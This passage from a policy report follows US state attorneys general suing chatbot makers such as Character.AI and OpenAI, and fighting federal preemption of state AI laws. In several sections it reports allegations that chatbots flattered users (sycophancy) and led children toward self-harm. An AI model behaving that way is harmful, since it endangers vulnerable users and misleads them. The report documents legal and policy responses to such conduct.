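Kentucky was the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to users. Russell Coleman, its Republican attorney general, filed the suit against Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, eight days before the deadline in the December letter. He accused the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

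### Bonta and Grok

Also in January 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexually explicit images, including some of children, that people had made with its Grok model without the consent of those depicted. The same week he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. In *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, he called the material "potentially illegal" and said that xAI appeared to be facilitating its production on a large scale.

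The letter was much more pointed than those of 2025. It concerned one company and one kind of output, and Bonta had already opened an investigation. Because the images themselves were the harm, the letter also avoided the hardest question about sycophancy, which is whether a chatbot's words caused someone's later actions. Bonta later told Reuters that the investigation was continuing and that his office was building an AI oversight unit, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The investigation does not appear to have produced a public settlement or court ruling.

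### OpenAI becomes the main target

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant in an 83-page complaint that treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web (2026). He alleged that OpenAI marketed the chatbot to children while concealing serious risks. He is running a separate criminal investigation.

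Eleven days later, OpenAI received the multistate subpoena about its treatment of users. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent it. Colorado was also among the states leading the investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* put the number of states at 42. The subpoena required OpenAI to produce documents on sycophancy, which the December letter had described as a possible violation of state law.

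The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose an investigation of this size to investors. The company promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protections in place, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that it also pointed to new safeguards for vulnerable users in the latest version of ChatGPT. The investigation seems to have produced no public findings by early December.

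Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their cases on October 14, and Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT's safety deceptively and failed to protect young users (Kite, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, 2026). Paxton asked for a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation (WBAP, *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban*, 2026). The ban would go further than any of the safeguards in the December letter.

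Paxton sued OpenAI less than two weeks before the Senate election he lost. Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was a major backer of his campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That is good reason to be suspicious of Paxton's choice of target and timing, but states without the same conflict of interest have made similar claims. His Democratic successor, Nathan Johnson, will have to decide whether to pursue the suit.

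### Free speech and causation

Chatbot companies' broadest defense is the First Amendment. If a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a state can't easily punish a company for their content. Character.AI used this argument against Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

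That ruling helps the states, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. The settlement left the free-speech question for another court to decide. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

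Florida's product-defect theory is partly a way around it, because the state can argue about missing warnings or weak age checks instead of what ChatGPT said. But some orders would still regulate what a chatbot says, such as one forbidding it to discuss suicide methods with a child. States would then probably have to defend the restriction as a narrow way of protecting children, which is still a much better position than Missouri's, where the dispute is over an unflattering opinion of a president.

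Proving causation may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death of the 16-year-old Californian, arguing in a November 2025 court filing that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. People who kill themselves often have several problems at once, so a court may struggle to determine what would have happened without the chatbot. The deaths in the December letter also came about in very different ways. One man died after a Meta chatbot invited him to New York, and another died in an encounter with police.

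Deception claims can avoid part of this problem, because a state seeking civil penalties generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, not that its chatbot caused a particular death. Internal documents about known risks are therefore especially valuable, which helps explain why the June subpoena was so broad. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these state lawsuits.

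### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and planned to auction its business, including users' conversations. Attorneys general intervened within two days. They told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), but at that point they only reserved the right to object. Their filing used figures from the company's own records that had appeared in the complaint from Kentucky's earlier lawsuit.

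On November 24, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's proposed sale of user chats. The sale covered data from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The buyer would also get IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some of the conversations were sexually explicit, and in others users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The only disclosed bidder was formed a day before the company selected it, according to Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026).

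The states had a simpler argument here than in the suits over self-harm, because they did not need to prove that a chatbot had injured anyone. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information, and federal bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that contradict such a promise.

The attorneys general got at least part of what they wanted. In early December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This exclusion followed the attorneys general's objection so closely that they probably deserve some credit for it. The sale still includes adults' chats and, presumably, those of children who gave a false age when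 they signed up.

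## Opposition to federal bans on state AI laws

Attorneys general can sue chatbot companies under state law unless Congress preempts that law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend most state regulation of AI for ten years. Attorneys general of both parties helped defeat the plan, but the White House and members of Congress have kept proposing new versions.

### The ten-year moratorium

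House Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, it would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category includes software that scores job applicants or loan applications. The ban covered both existing and future laws.

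The bill exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology, and laws with criminal penalties. General consumer-protection law would therefore probably have survived. But a company sued over a sycophantic chatbot could have argued that the state was regulating the design of its model, and the two sides might have litigated that question for years before reaching the harm.

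Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. A later draft attached the condition to $500 million in new money instead of the whole program of about $42 billion, though opponents argued that the wording still put existing grants at risk. A state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by turning down the money, which would have been easier for California than for a poor rural state.

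### The May 2025 letter and the Senate vote

On May 16, 2025, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, led the letter with two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. In all, 15 Republicans and 23 Democrats signed, along with the attorneys general of American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. The signers included Rob Bonta (Insurance Journal, 2025).

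The attorneys general warned that the ban would override state laws on AI-generated explicit images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, software that sets rents, and spam calls, while Congress had nothing to replace them with. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), Skrmetti said that state and federal efforts combined had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". They also argued that states would have to deal with problems nobody could yet foresee. This is a strong objection to a ten-year ban, since ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time.

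The House passed the bill six days later with the moratorium intact. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and protected some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

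The letter's effect on the Senate vote is difficult to judge. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that the vote followed a campaign by attorneys general and state lawmakers of both parties, but that sequence doesn't show that the letter influenced the result. The letter clearly failed to sway the House, and by the time the Senate voted, 17 Republican governors had also objected.

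The most suggestive evidence of the letter's influence is that one of its leaders was a Tennessee Republican, like Blackburn, the senator who killed the measure. But Blackburn had her own reasons to oppose it, including a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The vote margin also exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed.

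### The second round

The idea returned within months, this time with Trump's open support. On November 18, 2025, he called for "one Federal Standard" and said that state overregulation threatened economic growth, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). He asked Congress to put a ban in the annual defense bill, which almost always passes and therefore attracts proposals that might fail alone.

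Attorneys general sent a second letter to congressional leaders on November 25. The National Association of Attorneys General lists New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah as the lead states. Letitia James of New York said, "Every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The attorneys general defended much the same laws as in May. They also noted that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*).

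This letter had 36 signatories, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Republican attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia did not sign, although their offices had joined in May, while Idaho's Republican attorney general joined for the first time. Trump's personal involvement may have discouraged some of the five, but a missing signature is weak evidence of support for preemption. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* notes that Tim Griffin of Arkansas praised the removal of the ban.

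Weiser did not sign either, although he had helped lead the May letter. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he took a more flexible position, accepting that Congress could override state rules if the federal law was robust and state attorneys general could enforce it.

Other attorneys general who did not sign included Ken Paxton of Texas, James Uthmeier of Florida, Russell Coleman of Kentucky and Catherine Hanaway of Missouri. Paxton, Uthmeier and Coleman went on to sue chatbot companies in 2026, as did the attorneys general of Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia, who had not signed either. Their cases rely largely on general consumer-protection law, which most preemption proposals leave alone, so their states had less to lose from preemption than states with ambitious AI statutes.

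Congress passed the defense bill without a ban. Trump had already turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11. It contained two main threats:

- **Lawsuits.** The order told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that had them ineligible for part of the broadband program's funds. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

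An executive order cannot cancel a state law. As Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) also noted, state AI laws remain enforceable until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The interstate commerce argument is difficult for the government because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. The funding threat is weak for a different reason: the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to attach conditions to federal grants. A state that badly needs the money might still give in before a judge decides.

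The most prominent court case concerned Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order had singled out for criticism. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law the following month, before the court ruled on the main claims. The state acted under pressure, although many Colorado politicians had wanted to rewrite the law long before the suit.

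### Jackson and Brown's task force

Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, who both helped lead the November letter, were also trying to work with AI companies. Earlier that month they had announced a task force with the Attorney General Alliance, another association of attorneys general. OpenAI and Microsoft were the first companies to join. The task force planned to identify emerging risks, develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow, especially to protect children, and give attorneys general a permanent forum to coordinate their responses.

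The safeguards would be voluntary. The arrangement appeals to attorneys general because their offices employ few AI specialists and it gives them access to people who know how the products work. The danger is that companies will help write the standards by which attorneys general later judge them. OpenAI also had an interest in the preemption fight, since it was among the companies calling for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules. Its participation gave it little protection, as the multistate subpoena of June 2026 showed.

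The task force does not appear to have published any safeguards by early December 2026, and no full list of the participating attorneys general seems to be available. It may have been useful as a private channel, but outsiders can't check this.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for preemption is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. A developer that operates nationally might have to file different reports, on different schedules and under different definitions, in dozens of states. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but small ones may not. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

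For the most advanced models, though, the patchwork is less burdensome than this suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills on advanced AI up to June 2026. It found that the strictest proposals had failed and that the more modest ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. A company that already writes a safety framework does not face a huge extra cost when a state requires one. The cost argument is stronger for laws on hiring, lending or privacy, where state requirements differ more and many smaller firms have to comply.

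Supporters of preemption also argue that state rules will slow American companies and let China overtake them. That would be a serious problem, but there is little evidence of it so far. California has gone further than any other state in regulating AI, and it is home to several of the world's leading AI companies. But its main law on advanced models only took effect in January 2026, so there is little record of its effects.

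The constitutional argument for federal preemption is that AI is interstate commerce. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Congress has the power to prevent this, but it is less clear whether it should do so before passing adequate rules of its own.

Most attorneys general who signed the letters objected only to a ban that left nothing in place of state law, not to federal regulation itself. They also doubted that federal agencies would handle individual complaints as well as the states do. In a statement, Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield urged Congress to set standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*).

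The case for a single federal rule is strongest for how companies build and test their most powerful models, because a developer cannot easily run separate training processes for different states. The case is much weaker for the sale of AI products to the public, because companies already adapt to different state consumer laws and a state attorney general is often the first official to hear about harm.

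### Bargaining in 2026

By June 2026, proposals in Washington had moved beyond simple bans, and the White House was negotiating a deal with Congress to override some state AI laws. In exchange, the White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill requiring online platforms to protect minors. Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium a year earlier, led the talks, according to Tech Times. The deal put attorneys general in a difficult position because many wanted stronger protections for children but did not want to give up their own enforcement powers to get them. The negotiators had not reached an agreement when the talks became public.

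Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, labor and civil society groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

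On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all of them concerned with catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The section on state law has no expiry date. It preserves several state powers:

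- enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulating businesses and people who use AI, including through consumer-protection law, as long as this places no obligations on how developers build or release models;
- protecting minors from harms caused by AI;
- setting rules for state governments' own use of AI.

Most of the lawsuits over chatbots and children would probably survive under these terms. Bonta's case against OpenAI probably would too, since it also relies on general laws, though OpenAI could argue that a court order dictating how it tests models is an obligation the bill forbids. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, is more likely to be preempted because it covers disclosure and incident reporting. The outcome could depend on the word "new", which the bill does not define. California would argue that SB 53 is exempt because it predates the bill.

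In return, the bill would give attorneys general who opted in copies of the audit reports on the largest developers and let them sue over violations of the auditing rules. Penalties could be up to $1 million per violation per day, far above the rate Bonta is seeking in his current lawsuit. But a federal suit would block or suspend a state suit over the same violations, so the US attorney general could take over in practice. Only federal officials could issue emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which is the bill's strongest power.

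A Senate draft reported in September went further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws while imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

Later that month, 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate AI immediately. They cited the Hugging Face break-in and called for federal oversight of safety testing, publication of findings after incidents, safety decisions free from profit pressure, and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also insisted that Congress leave state laws in place and give state officials full authority to enforce federal AI laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The FRONTIER Act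 meets only part of this last demand.

The 26 signatories represent 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Some reports gave the number of states as 23, a count that comes from ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). The article names New York and 23 other states, so the headline apparently left New York out.

*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General, emphasized that the coalition was bipartisan, but Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican among the 24 state attorneys general. Fifteen Republicans had signed in May 2025 and 11 in November 2025. Skrmetti, Formella and Brown, who had each helped lead an earlier letter, did not sign this one. Republicans may have become less willing to defy Trump over preemption, but the new letter also asked for much more than the old ones, including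 an international effort to slow AI down, which a conservative could dislike while still opposing a ban on state laws.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
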